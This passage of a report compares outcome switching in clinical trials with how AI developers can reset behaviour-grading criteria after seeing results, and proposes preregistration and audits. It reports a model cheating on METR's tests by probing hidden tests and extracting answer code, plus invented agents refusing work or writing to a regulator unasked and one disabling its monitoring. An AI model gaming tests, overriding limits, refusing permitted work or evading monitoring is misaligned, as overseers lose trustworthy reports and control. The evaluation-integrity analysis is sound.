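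The European figure isn't directly comparable with the American one because it measures whether results were reported on time, not whether they were reported at all.

### Penalties up to 2026

The US law allows heavy fines. Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) describes how the FDA applies it. The agency first sends a warning and gives the sponsor 30 days to respond. If the information is still missing, the FDA publishes a Notice of Noncompliance and gives the sponsor another 30 days. It then decides whether to seek a fine of up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each day the violation continues. A year's delay could therefore bring a fine of about $3.7 million. FDA slides also mention loss of grant funding, injunctions and criminal prosecution.

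In practice the FDA has rarely gone past the first warning. In July 2026 its public list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, showed eight notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more letters in October 2026, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex. That makes at least ten in five and a half years, or roughly one for every 300 trials covered by the reminders of March 2026.

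The few notices the FDA has sent seem to have worked, so the obvious remedy for unreported results would be to send more. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* describes two of them. Acceleron Pharma had abandoned a cancer drug after a Phase 2 trial and published the results behind a paywall in 2019, but added them to the registry only after the FDA threatened a fine. Ocugen had not posted the results of a trial in which its dry eye drug missed its primary outcomes, but did so within the 30-day deadline. The campaign group UAEM (Universities Allied for Essential Medicines), which criticizes the FDA for never imposing a fine, also says that notices have been highly successful.

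The NIH can impose a different sanction by denying grants to researchers who have not reported earlier trials. This could deter a university team, but it means little to a company that pays for its own trials. Neither agency makes it easy to see how well sponsors comply. The FDA does not track compliance publicly, so Oxford's Bennett Institute runs its own tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*

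Even perfect enforcement of the registration rules would not directly punish outcome switching. The FDA can issue a notice if a sponsor fails to register a trial or submit required information, or knowingly submits something false or misleading. A sponsor that registers on time, posts every result, and then publishes an article about a different outcome has done none of these things. The journal's editors decide whether the authors have to declare the change, and in the COMPare audits editors were often unwilling to insist.

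### Detecting a change and preventing it

The strongest case for registration is that it lets outsiders see changes they would otherwise miss. Deborah Zarin and Tony Tse, who worked on ClinicalTrials.gov, make this case using Study 329 in *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* (2016). They divide public information about a trial into three levels: a registry entry made in advance, summary results for every planned outcome, and the records of individual patients.

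The first two levels would have exposed most of what was wrong with the 2001 article. Readers could have seen from an archived registry entry which outcomes the authors had dropped or added, and posted results would have given them the figures for every planned outcome without the authors' conclusions. Only the mislabeling of suicidal behavior took patient records to detect, and the reanalysis team read those for 34% of the 275 participants.

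Zarin and Tse have an interest in showing that their registry is useful, but they are right about the outcomes. A dated registry entry could also have settled the dispute over whether GSK chose the new outcomes before unblinding, without anyone needing to ask the company for the missing analysis plan.

Registration has limits even for detecting changes. As in the remdesivir trial, outsiders can tell from the registry when an entry was edited, but not what the researchers knew when they decided on the change.

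Readers also have to compare the registered outcomes with the published ones. Zarin and Tse write that registration allows people to check outcomes "if done and used appropriately," but it is often not used appropriately. Few doctors can spare the hour or more that the COMPare team needed for each article.

Registration makes changes detectable, but there is no good evidence that it prevents them on its own. To prevent them, someone with the power to reject the report must compare it with the plan before the sponsor benefits from it. The FDA can do this when a company applies for approval. Journal editors can do it when a company submits an article, by refusing to publish until the authors declare every change. Editors at the journals that COMPare audited could check the registry entries as easily as the COMPare team could, but they still published articles with undeclared changes.

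## How criteria for correct AI behavior can be settled after the results

When an AI developer tests whether its model behaves correctly, the equivalent of a trial protocol is a behavior specification, a set of test scenarios, and instructions for grading the model's responses. The developer often writes all three documents and can change any of them after seeing what the model did.

### From specification to published rate

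OpenAI has made much of this process public. In March 2026 it released a set of tests for the Model Spec, its behavior specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents them as a measure of how well models follow the specification. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the tests cover as many of the specification's rules as possible with a small number of examples.

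A developer that runs such tests has to make a series of decisions, and each of them can come after the results.

| Step | What the developer decides | How the results can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Which behavior is correct | Staff see how the model behaves and rewrite the rule |
| Interpretation | What a vague rule means in a particular case | They choose a reading once they know which one the model satisfies |
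| Scenarios | Which situations to test, and in what words | They drop a scenario as unrealistic after the model does badly in it |
| Setup | Which model version, settings and tools to use | They try several setups and keep the best |
| Grading | Which responses pass, and who or what grades them | They rewrite the grading instructions after reading the failures |
| Calculation | Which runs to count, and how to combine them | They exclude unreadable or unfinished responses |
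| Publication | Which rates to report | They leave out the worst ones |

Any of these changes could be an improvement, since some scenarios are unrealistic and some graders fail good answers. But if staff look for such faults only when a rate disappoints them, the corrections will mostly move rates in the direction staff want.

Dropping a bad rate from a report is the same as dropping an outcome from a journal article. Changing how criteria are interpreted or answers are graded is closer to redefining an outcome, and just as easy to miss. A developer can publish an "honesty score" for two successive models under the same name, even though the standard for a passing answer changed between them.

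### How OpenAI and Anthropic revise their specifications

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. Later versions carry a date, such as October 27 for OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). When the company released a major update in February 2025, it said it would put new versions in a public repository but not write a blog post about each one (OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025)). Outsiders can therefore compare versions, much as they can with a trial registry, but they have to check for changes that OpenAI doesn't announce.

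Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final text. The authors usually describe behavior they expect from the company's models within about three months. OpenAI says it usually updates the text in response to public criticism, problems found in testing, new safety policies, and new products. One problem it mentions is wording that reasonable people could interpret differently.

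When training produces a model that breaks the rules, OpenAI says it treats this as a serious bug and its staff work "either to adjust behavior or the Model Spec to bring them into alignment." In a drug trial, the equivalent of adjusting the Model Spec would be changing the primary outcome because the drug had missed it.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Model Spec is also a design document. Sometimes a model's behavior shows that a rule was badly written or is no longer needed. For example, OpenAI used to advise its models to show their working before answering hard calculation problems, but newer models learn to do this in training. The company compares the Model Spec to a written constitution that needs case law, since nobody can foresee every situation. It adds that it has to make changes openly because the rules are published.

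This is a good reason to revise a specification, but it doesn't justify grading old behavior by the new rule without saying so. Staff who rewrite a rule because of one set of responses and then test the model on fresh ones are following the two-stage approach that Evans allows in very large trials. But if they regrade the original responses and report a higher pass rate, they are applying a post hoc standard.

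A milder version of this problem affects OpenAI's chart of compliance over time. The company graded older models against policies it wrote after those models were built. An older model could have followed every rule in force at its release and still failed some of the tests, which makes newer models look better by comparison. OpenAI discloses this and says the effect is small and most of the improvement is genuine.

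Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It consists mostly of explanations of values and reasons, with few fixed rules. Anthropic said that it expected to revise the document as its understanding improved, and that parts of it might prove wrong. A specification that relies on the model's judgment may suit unforeseen cases better, but it also leaves the developer more to decide when writing the grading instructions.

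#### Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders

Both companies have had to decide what a model should do if it discovers a crime while working. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to adopt goals of their own, such as enforcing the law, for instance by whistleblowing.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution sets a similar rule but presents it as temporary. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to an outside body after exhausting other options. For now, it wants Claude to rule this out unless someone has authorized the report. Its reasons are that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for or decline to take part.

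Anthropic may be right to leave room to change the rule. But if it later permits such reports, a response that fails a test today would pass the same test then, so a published failure rate will mean little unless readers know which version of the rule it is based on.

### An invented example with 200 runs

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent that checks a company's invoices. In every run, the agent comes across evidence that a manager is committing fraud. The developer runs the test 200 times. In 120 runs the agent tells the user what it found, in 50 it refuses to continue, and in 30 it writes to a regulator. (The company, the agent and all the numbers are invented.)

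The failure rate depends on which of these responses are wrong. If only contacting outsiders is wrong, the agent failed in 30 of 200 runs, or 15%. If only refusing to keep working is wrong, the rate is 25%. If both are wrong, it is 40%.

Each of these rules is defensible. An agent that writes to a regulator may have misread the invoices, and nobody gave it the authority to accuse anyone, while one that stops work may leave an honest user without payroll that week. Under the January 2026 constitution, the rate would probably be 15%, since Anthropic lets Claude decline but not contact outsiders on its own initiative.

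Suppose the developer has a second agent, which told the user in 140 runs, refused in 10, and wrote to the regulator in 50.

| What counts as a failure | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to the regulator | 15% | 25% |
| Refusing to continue | 25% | 5% |
| Either one | 40% | 30% |

The first agent is better under one rule and worse under the other two. If the second agent is the developer's new product, the developer's staff have a reason to decide that refusal is the real problem.

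A reader would not learn this from the usual statistics. The 95% confidence interval around the first agent's 15% is about 10% to 20%. It reflects only chance variation between sets of 200 runs, and both 25% and 40% fall outside it.

An AI developer can also switch criteria more easily than a drug company can switch outcomes. In the migraine trial, the company could switch to painkiller use only because the figures for it happened to look good. The AI developer can get a different failure rate without relying on luck or running anything again, by changing which of the same 200 responses count as failures.

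A developer can also settle the criteria after the results without rewriting its specification. Suppose the specification says that an agent should "raise concerns through appropriate channels," and staff have promised not to release an agent with a failure rate above 20%. In 200 test runs, the agent fails 80 times, or 40%, and 50 of those failures are refusals. Staff could then decide that declining to work is one way of raising a concern, which lowers the rate to 15%. The phrase "appropriate channels" leaves this open, just as "glycaemic control" did in the CASCADE trial. Staff could also exclude the 50 refusals as unfinished runs, which would leave 30 failures in 150 runs, or exactly 20%, and so within the limit.

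An honest team might make either decision, so an outsider could not tell from the rate alone whether the results had influenced it.

### How METR counted cheating

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published a real case of this kind in June 2026. It was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

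GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

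| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behavior. The interval in the middle row is so wide because discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model.

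METR had a standard rule before it tested this model, so it did not choose the 11.3-hour figure for the sake of the result. It is harder to say whether the rule is a good one. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, but counting it as a success gives the model credit for cheating. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

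METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and that METR's conclusions did not change, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public material.

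The case concerns what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. But cheating is also a matter of tendency, and METR mentions that how often a model cheats can depend on the exact wording of the task. If a developer added "do not look for the tests" to its instructions, the model might cheat less, and the developer would have a clearer basis for calling any remaining cheating a failure.

### Keyword matching and an AI judge

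Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared scoring methods on tests closer to a behavior specification. The study tested whether models still give safe answers inside a scaffold, the software that organizes a model's work, for example by splitting a question into parts. It covered six models and 60,112 scored responses on four benchmarks, which test bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and whether a model refuses the right requests.

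Scoring the refusal benchmark requires deciding whether each response is a refusal. Gringras had preregistered an AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but in an earlier version of the paper he used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. When he later scored all 11,622 responses with both methods, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.35 out of 1.

The choice affected four of five exploratory findings:

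- A 28.6-point drop in one measure of agreement disappeared.
- For the model DeepSeek V3.2, an apparent 14.2-point softening of its limits became a change of 3.6 points in the opposite direction.
- An estimated rate of information leaking between parts of a scaffold fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.
- A supposed division of the models into three types held up only in part.

The fifth finding, that one scaffold made models refuse fewer harmless requests, held under both scoring methods. The drop was 15.3 points with keyword scoring and 13.7 with the judge. Gringras describes the first two findings as reversed, but only the DeepSeek result changed direction.

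The judge is probably more accurate than the keywords, though its labels can also be wrong. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same label in about 95% of the comparisons. In a much smaller sample, GPT-5.2's agreement with the original labels on this benchmark was only 0.49.

Because the scoring method was in the preregistration, readers can see that the keyword program departed from the plan. Gringras went back to the judge after he knew the keyword results, but he had chosen that method before there were any results. He also discloses the change. Without the preregistration, readers could not tell this correction from a switch.

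Preregistering the test met the condition on timing but did not prevent him from choosing a bad one. The items he had registered as a measure of sycophancy turned out to be factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses a certain mechanism. He added a proper sycophancy benchmark in an addendum and kept the original items as a control with no safety content.

#### The same questions in two formats

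Gringras also gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. On 70 sycophancy questions, the models resisted the user's opinion 33.7% of the time with options and 53.3% without them. GPT-5.2 did best with options (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6), while Opus 4.6 did best without them (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). A developer could accurately advertise either model as the least sycophantic of the five by choosing which format to report.

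The two formats also used different scoring, because a program can read a chosen option but a free answer needs an AI judge. Gringras therefore can't say how much of the gap comes from the models' behavior rather than the grading.

Even how a study handles unreadable answers can affect its results. With one scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 1.6 points if Gringras counted such answers as unsafe, and rose by 0.6 points if they were left out.

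Some results hardly depended on these choices. Gringras's main finding was that a scaffold that splits up questions lowers measured safety by 7.3 points on average. He repeated the analysis in 18 ways, varying the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers, and the effect was negative and significant every time. In a broader set of 256 analyses, the effect was also negative in 249. How much a result depends on the criterion therefore has to be measured case by case.

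### Vaccaro's 2,430 experiments

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much freedom researchers have before the grading stage. She tested AI models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has just heard. For instance, people who are first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 miles tend to guess a higher figure for its length.

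Vaccaro varied six features of the experiment and ran every combination:

9 models × 3 system prompts × 3 anchor distances × 3 ways of presenting the anchor × 5 questions × 2 rules for outliers = 2,430

For each combination she calculated an index of the anchor's effect, where zero means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick combinations from this set to argue that AI models share the human bias, that they lack it, or that they have the opposite one. The same researcher could also select matching results from three companies' models and present them as a robustness check.

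This is weaker evidence about grading criteria than the number 2,430 makes it seem. Only one of the six features, the rule for outliers, concerns how researchers handle the data. The other five change the experiment itself, and some of the spread may reflect real differences, since one model may well be more prone to anchoring than another. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and draws no conclusion about whether models anchor. Anchoring is also not a safety property. The simulation does support a warning that a developer that tries many scenarios and setups and reports only a few can get very different answers without changing its grading rule.

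Researchers can replace an unwelcome result more easily in AI than in medicine. A drug company that dislikes the result of its trial may need years and millions of dollars to run another. Vaccaro notes that trying another configuration of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, and that the abandoned configurations usually don't appear in the published work. She proposes a preregistration template to address this.

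### Corrections made after the scores are known

Graders make mistakes, and researchers often discover them only by looking at the results. Gringras found two errors by reading responses alongside their scores. One was a fault in the program that extracted answers, which had created a false 48-point gap on the factual questions. The other was a missing formatting step that made models seem never to express uncertainty.

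Errors like these should obviously be corrected, even if that means changing a fixed plan. But both produced results strange enough to make someone check. An error that raised a developer's score by 5 points, as its staff had hoped, might never be noticed. The corrections as a whole could therefore be biased even if each one was right.

It therefore helps to know whose results a correction improves. When OpenAI tested models from its competitor Anthropic for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), an automated grader made errors in one scenario. Once OpenAI took these into account, the Claude models did as well as its own o3. OpenAI made this adjustment after seeing the scores, but it helped a competitor, which is the reverse of what a company would do to rescue its own result. This was only one scenario, and OpenAI's models did better on the jailbreak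 tests overall.

### Sensitivity is not proof of switching

None of these cases shows a developer changing a criterion to make its model pass. METR is an outside evaluator that applied its usual rule and published the alternatives. Gringras and Vaccaro are university researchers who measured how much such choices matter. Their results show that a developer could change a rate considerably by changing a criterion, but not whether or how often developers have done so. Researchers have documented actual switches in drug trials.

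Documenting a case in AI would require the grading instructions from before and after a change, the dates on which staff saw the results, and preferably a record of why they made the change. The public history of the Model Spec includes the dates of changes to the specification, but not when OpenAI's staff first saw the behavior that led to a change. Answering the equivalent questions about Study 329 required meeting minutes, drafts and sworn testimony.

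In at least one public case, a developer kept to its criterion. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that OpenAI acknowledged that its Model Spec explicitly discourages this, and attributed the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI could have tried to redefine the behavior as warmth, but it had already published a rule against sycophancy.

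That rule helped people recognize one conspicuous failure, but they still couldn't see from it how often OpenAI's models broke the other rules. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Chan argues that developers should also report how closely their models follow their specifications and how they ensure this. If they do, readers will have more rates to compare and more reason to ask when the developer decided what counted as a failure.

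## Which trial safeguards carry over to AI behavior criteria

An AI developer that wants outsiders to trust its failure rates can adapt six safeguards from clinical trials for tests of AI behavior. Some are cheaper to apply in AI than in medicine. Developers have adopted few of them, and there are ways to evade each one.

| Safeguard in trials | Equivalent for AI behavior tests | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
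| Dated protocol | Grading rule lodged before the first run | Some research teams; proposed for developers |
| Registry edit history | Public versions of the specification and grading instructions, with reasons for changes | OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec |
| Original outcome reported beside the new one | Same responses graded under the old and new rules | Occasional |
| Results for every planned outcome | Results for every scenario and run | Some research teams; proposed for developers |
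| "Post hoc" label | Unplanned findings labeled as exploratory | Some research papers |
| Outside check of the report against the plan | Auditor compares the lodged rule with the published rate | Mostly proposed |

### A dated grading rule

A trial's protocol and registry entry show what counted as success before anyone had results. An AI developer would need a dated record of everything that determines the failure rate. In the invented invoice example, before the first of the 200 runs, staff would have to write down whether an agent's refusal to continue counts as a failure.

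Under Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers specify the exact model version, its settings and the full text of every prompt. If another AI model does the grading, they record its version and instructions too. They also decide in advance how to treat refusals and unreadable answers, which outcome is primary, and what result would support their hypothesis. They can commit to planned changes, such as using harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%.

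*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a six-phase procedure for a whole evaluation. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase, before they collect data, and explain any deviations in their final report. Two features would weaken the procedure as a check on a developer. Evaluators may keep the registration private, and they may adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the data. They have to explain the adjustment later, but a developer could still use this step to change a grading rule after reading the model's failures. Carro and colleagues designed the procedure mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and have so far illustrated it with five existing studies and one hypothetical case.

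In a third proposal, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Developers should state what results would have falsified their conclusions and whether they had preregistered those conditions. A developer that had not preregistered them can satisfy this item by saying so. The standard covers what a model can do rather than what it tends to do, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be easy to extend to other areas. The question about falsification would suit behavior tests well, because a developer that claims its agent stays within its authority would have to name the failure rate at which it would have withdrawn the claim.

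Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends four reforms for tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful behavior: preregistration, fuller reporting, test sets that independent bodies keep secret, and independent evaluation. Preregistration would cover the types of harm, the harm rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. Kaur sets the deadline for registration as "before deployment decisions are made," but it should be before the first test run. Otherwise, a developer could run the test, read the results, choose its criteria and still register them before deciding whether to release the model.

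Some evaluators already preregister. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2024 that it did, according to Carro and colleagues, and some research teams do too, including Gringras in his study of scaffolds. But Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI research venues do not require preregistration, and that workshops on it at a leading AI conference in 2020 and 2021 drew few submissions. A public, dated grading rule for developers' tests of their own behavior specifications still appears to be only a proposal.

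A developer could evade the safeguard by writing a vague rule, as in the CASCADE trial. It could also lodge several plans privately and reveal only the one that fits the results, so the registry would have to show how many plans the developer lodged for each test. The developer could keep its scenarios secret, so that nobody trains a model on them, by publishing only a digital fingerprint of the file that contains them. If anyone altered the file later, the fingerprint would no longer match.

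#### When an experiment costs a dollar

The economist John Horton and his co-authors doubt that preregistration is useful for experiments on AI models. They argue that preregistration helps in traditional research because experiments are expensive. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be."

Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can keep trying setups until one works. She thinks preregistration can limit these repeated attempts now that cost no longer does. She compares it with registering reviews of existing studies. Researchers can also reanalyze those studies endlessly for free, yet many experts endorse registering the reviews.

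Vaccaro is right about the danger, and her 2,430 versions of one experiment illustrate it. The comparison with reviews is weaker support, because it shows only that experts value registration, not that it works. Her claim about friction holds only if researchers register before they run the experiments, because registration adds no work to runs they have already made in private.

Vaccaro argues that shared code lets others repeat the final experiment but does not reveal the versions that researchers tried and abandoned. She adds that reviewers rarely have time to test alternatives. These points answer a better version of the objection, which is that anyone can easily expose a false result by rerunning the experiment. Her answer is even stronger for AI developers, because outsiders often can't rerun a developer's test at all. The scenarios may be secret, and the developer may have tested a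 version of the model that it never released.

#### Plans registered after private runs

A developer could run a test many times in private, find a setup that gives a good result, and then register that setup as its plan. Drug companies can rarely afford to repeat a trial this way.

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose their pilot history, including how many prompts and models they tried, and attest that data collection has not begun. She accepts that researchers can still lie, but argues that a record makes lying riskier and easier to detect.

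Requiring developers to disclose their private runs should work reasonably well for honest teams, who might otherwise forget how much they tried or not think to mention it. It does much less against a developer with a product to sell. Outsiders see only the public registration, so they can't check the disclosure against the private runs. A false statement becomes risky only if an auditor can read the developer's logs or an employee is likely to speak up.

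Carro and colleagues rely on reviewer feedback instead. If reviewers can demand changes to a public plan before the evaluation starts, a team that has already finished its runs risks having to repeat them. But repeating runs is cheap, so this deterrent is weaker in AI than in fields where data are expensive.

A more promising answer comes from *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026), which proposes that researchers refine their method on current models, register it, and then use the first eligible model released afterward. The researchers must define "eligible" precisely enough for a third party to decide whether a new model qualifies.

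Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, AI models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day was lower about half the time. The team used 11 setups and 20 models. When a setup produced a false effect on one model, it didn't produce it on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In a preregistered test on a new model, 6 of 7 such setups failed to reproduce the false effect.

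Chance could explain much of the diary figure. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. With 100 pairs of days, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% in about 31% of tries. Roughly 69% of those flukes would therefore disappear on the next model by chance, close to the 72.7% they found. Testing on new diaries might have worked about as well as testing on a new model. The review result is harder to explain by chance, because guessing would have labeled far more than a few reviews as AI-generated.

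A developer could adopt the idea by fixing its scenarios and grading rule before it trains its next model, then publishing that model's failure rate whatever it turns out to be. The protection would be weaker than in the study. When Thomas and colleagues looked at models from a single company, they could promise only that at least half of the false effects would disappear. A developer could also train its next model on the test scenarios. Kaur recommends that an independent body hold secret test sets, which would make that harder.

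### A public version history with reasons

OpenAI's public repository already records changes to the Model Spec, as a registry's edit history does for a trial. But the history would also have to include the scenarios and grading instructions, because in the invoice example staff cut the failure rate from 40% to 15% by reinterpreting "appropriate channels" without changing the specification.

Each change to the criteria should come with a reason and a statement of whether staff had already seen results that the change would affect. The CONSORT checklist includes only the reason. A developer could evade the safeguard by giving an uninformative reason, or by hiding one convenient change among fifty harmless ones in the same update.

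#### Laws on publishing and explaining changes

Lawmakers have recently imposed a duty of this kind for a related document, the safety framework, in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models.

| Rule | Status | Duty when a safety framework changes | Does it cover behavior specifications? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Not as such |
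| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Largely follows California's law, as amended | Not as such |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act | Record how and why the framework changed, with a date and version number | Yes, in reports to the regulator |

California's SB 53 covers large developers and catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. These risks include a model escaping its developer's control, so some tests of behavior may fall under a developer's framework under the law. A rule about sycophancy, or about what an agent should do when it finds fraud, normally would not, so OpenAI or Anthropic could rewrite it without having to justify the change under SB 53.

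The EU code comes closer. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report must contain or link to a specification of how they intend the model to behave, including the principles it should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. Carro and colleagues note that signatories must also run state-of-the-art evaluations of the relevant risks.

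This gives a regulator a dated copy of the behavior specification, which is a useful start, but the public may not see the report. None of the three rules requires a developer to file its grading instructions before it tests a model, so a developer could comply with all three and still choose its pass mark after seeing the results.

### Results under the old and the new rule

The remdesivir team reported its original outcome beside the new one, so readers could judge the effect of the change.

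This safeguard works better in AI than in medicine. If a drug company never measured migraine days, nobody can recover that data after the trial. An AI developer that has saved its model's responses can regrade them all under any rule, often at little cost.

Suppose the developer in the invoice example at first counts only writing to the regulator as a failure. When it tests its second agent, it changes the rule so that only refusing to continue counts. The failure rates are then:

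| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 15% | 25% |
| Second agent | 25% | 5% |

If the developer publishes each agent's failure rate only under the rule in force at the time, the rate appears to fall from 15% to 5%. The full table shows that it fell even further under the new rule but rose under the old one, so readers can decide which kind of failure matters more.

METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of treating cheating. OpenAI could do the same for its chart of compliance with the Model Spec by also grading older models against the policies in force when it released them. Vaccaro suggests preregistering a set of reasonable versions and a rule for combining them, such as reporting the worst case.

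A developer that has changed its rule several times could evade this by choosing whichever old version makes it look best in the comparison, or by deleting the old responses. A public version history would expose the selective choice, and a duty to keep the responses would prevent the deletion.

### Results for every scenario and run

US law requires trial sponsors to post results for every primary and secondary outcome, although many sponsors don't. The AI equivalent is to report every scenario and every run, including the ones that went badly.

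Leaving out runs matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time. A test of 100 independent runs will show no failures with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

If the developer runs five such tests, the chance that at least one is clean is

1 − (1 − 0.37)^5 ≈ 90%

The developer could then truthfully publish a test with no failures in 100 runs. If it had to report all 500 runs, the chance of reporting no failures would be under 1%.

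Under Vaccaro's template, researchers list every model and prompt variant they plan to test, then report the results for all of them. In her example, a team that planned to test three models and reports all three offers much stronger evidence than one that tested six and reports only the three that worked.

There is some evidence that developers report selectively. McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found that companies tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. That research concerned general ability rather than safety, but a developer could choose among variants in the same way to get a low failure rate.

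Readers often can't tell how many runs a rate is based on. Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. The share of harmful responses, which matters more to users, is therefore unknown. A developer that hasn't decided beforehand whether to count prompts or responses can choose whichever gives the lower rate.

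Kaur calls the review of the nine documents preliminary, but a much larger analysis also found serious gaps. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, evaluators had left out at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The team's reporting framework includes preregistration, but its tool leaves advance plans to separate registries because evaluators seldom publish those plans with their results.

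The easiest way to evade full reporting is to describe an unwelcome run as a pilot or a debugging session. To prevent this, *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a paper on a system for writing personalized content, fixed the dataset, scoring rules and stopping conditions before the formal test. It also limited the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt. It did not allow results from a later version tuned on the formal dataset to count as independent confirmation. A large AI developer could follow the same rules, but outsiders would need access to its logs to know whether it had.

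Some scenarios, such as detailed questions about biological weapons, are too dangerous to publish. For these, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in their report.

### Labels for unplanned findings

In a trial report, the label "post hoc" tells readers to treat a result as a hypothesis until someone tests it on new patients.

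Vaccaro asks for the same label in AI experiments. Some critics worry that compulsory preregistration would discourage unplanned exploration, which has produced some of the field's most important findings. She answers that researchers can still explore and publish what they find if they label it, then confirm it in a preregistered follow-up. Goldacre gave a similar answer to COMPare's critics. This argument is more convincing in AI, where a follow-up may take days instead of years.

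The label "exploratory" is easy to add, and careful researchers already use it. Gringras, for example, applied it to his five secondary findings. But a developer could misuse it to dismiss unfavorable results. If an agent unexpectedly tries to disable its own monitoring in one run, staff could call the finding exploratory and leave it out of the headline rate.

For harmful behavior, an unplanned finding can be stronger evidence than a planned one. Kaur calculates how well the possible results of a 520-prompt test distinguish a given harm rate from one half as high. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 750, a single harmful response is stronger evidence than a clean result, because the test would probably have missed such a rare behavior anyway. Developers should therefore label unplanned successes as exploratory, but report unplanned failures prominently and try to reproduce them. Similarly,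 drug trial researchers are already expected to report serious side effects that nobody predicted.

### Outside comparison of the plan with the report

The other safeguards accomplish little if nobody checks compliance. Few readers will spend the hours that COMPare's researchers needed for each article. Comparing a filed grading rule with a published failure rate should take less time if both are in a standard format. Language models could do the first pass, as they already have for trial registries.

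Outsiders rarely repeat developers' tests. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks in their collection had results from only one party. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Such differences can have innocent causes, such as different settings, but a reader who sees only one score won't know that they exist.

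*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough check. Independent auditors would get secure access to a developer's confidential material, including models, training processes, internal records and staff. They would verify the developer's claims and compare its practices with its stated safety policies, regulations and industry practice. With that access they could also find private test runs, and Vaccaro's disclosure rule needs that check to be credible.

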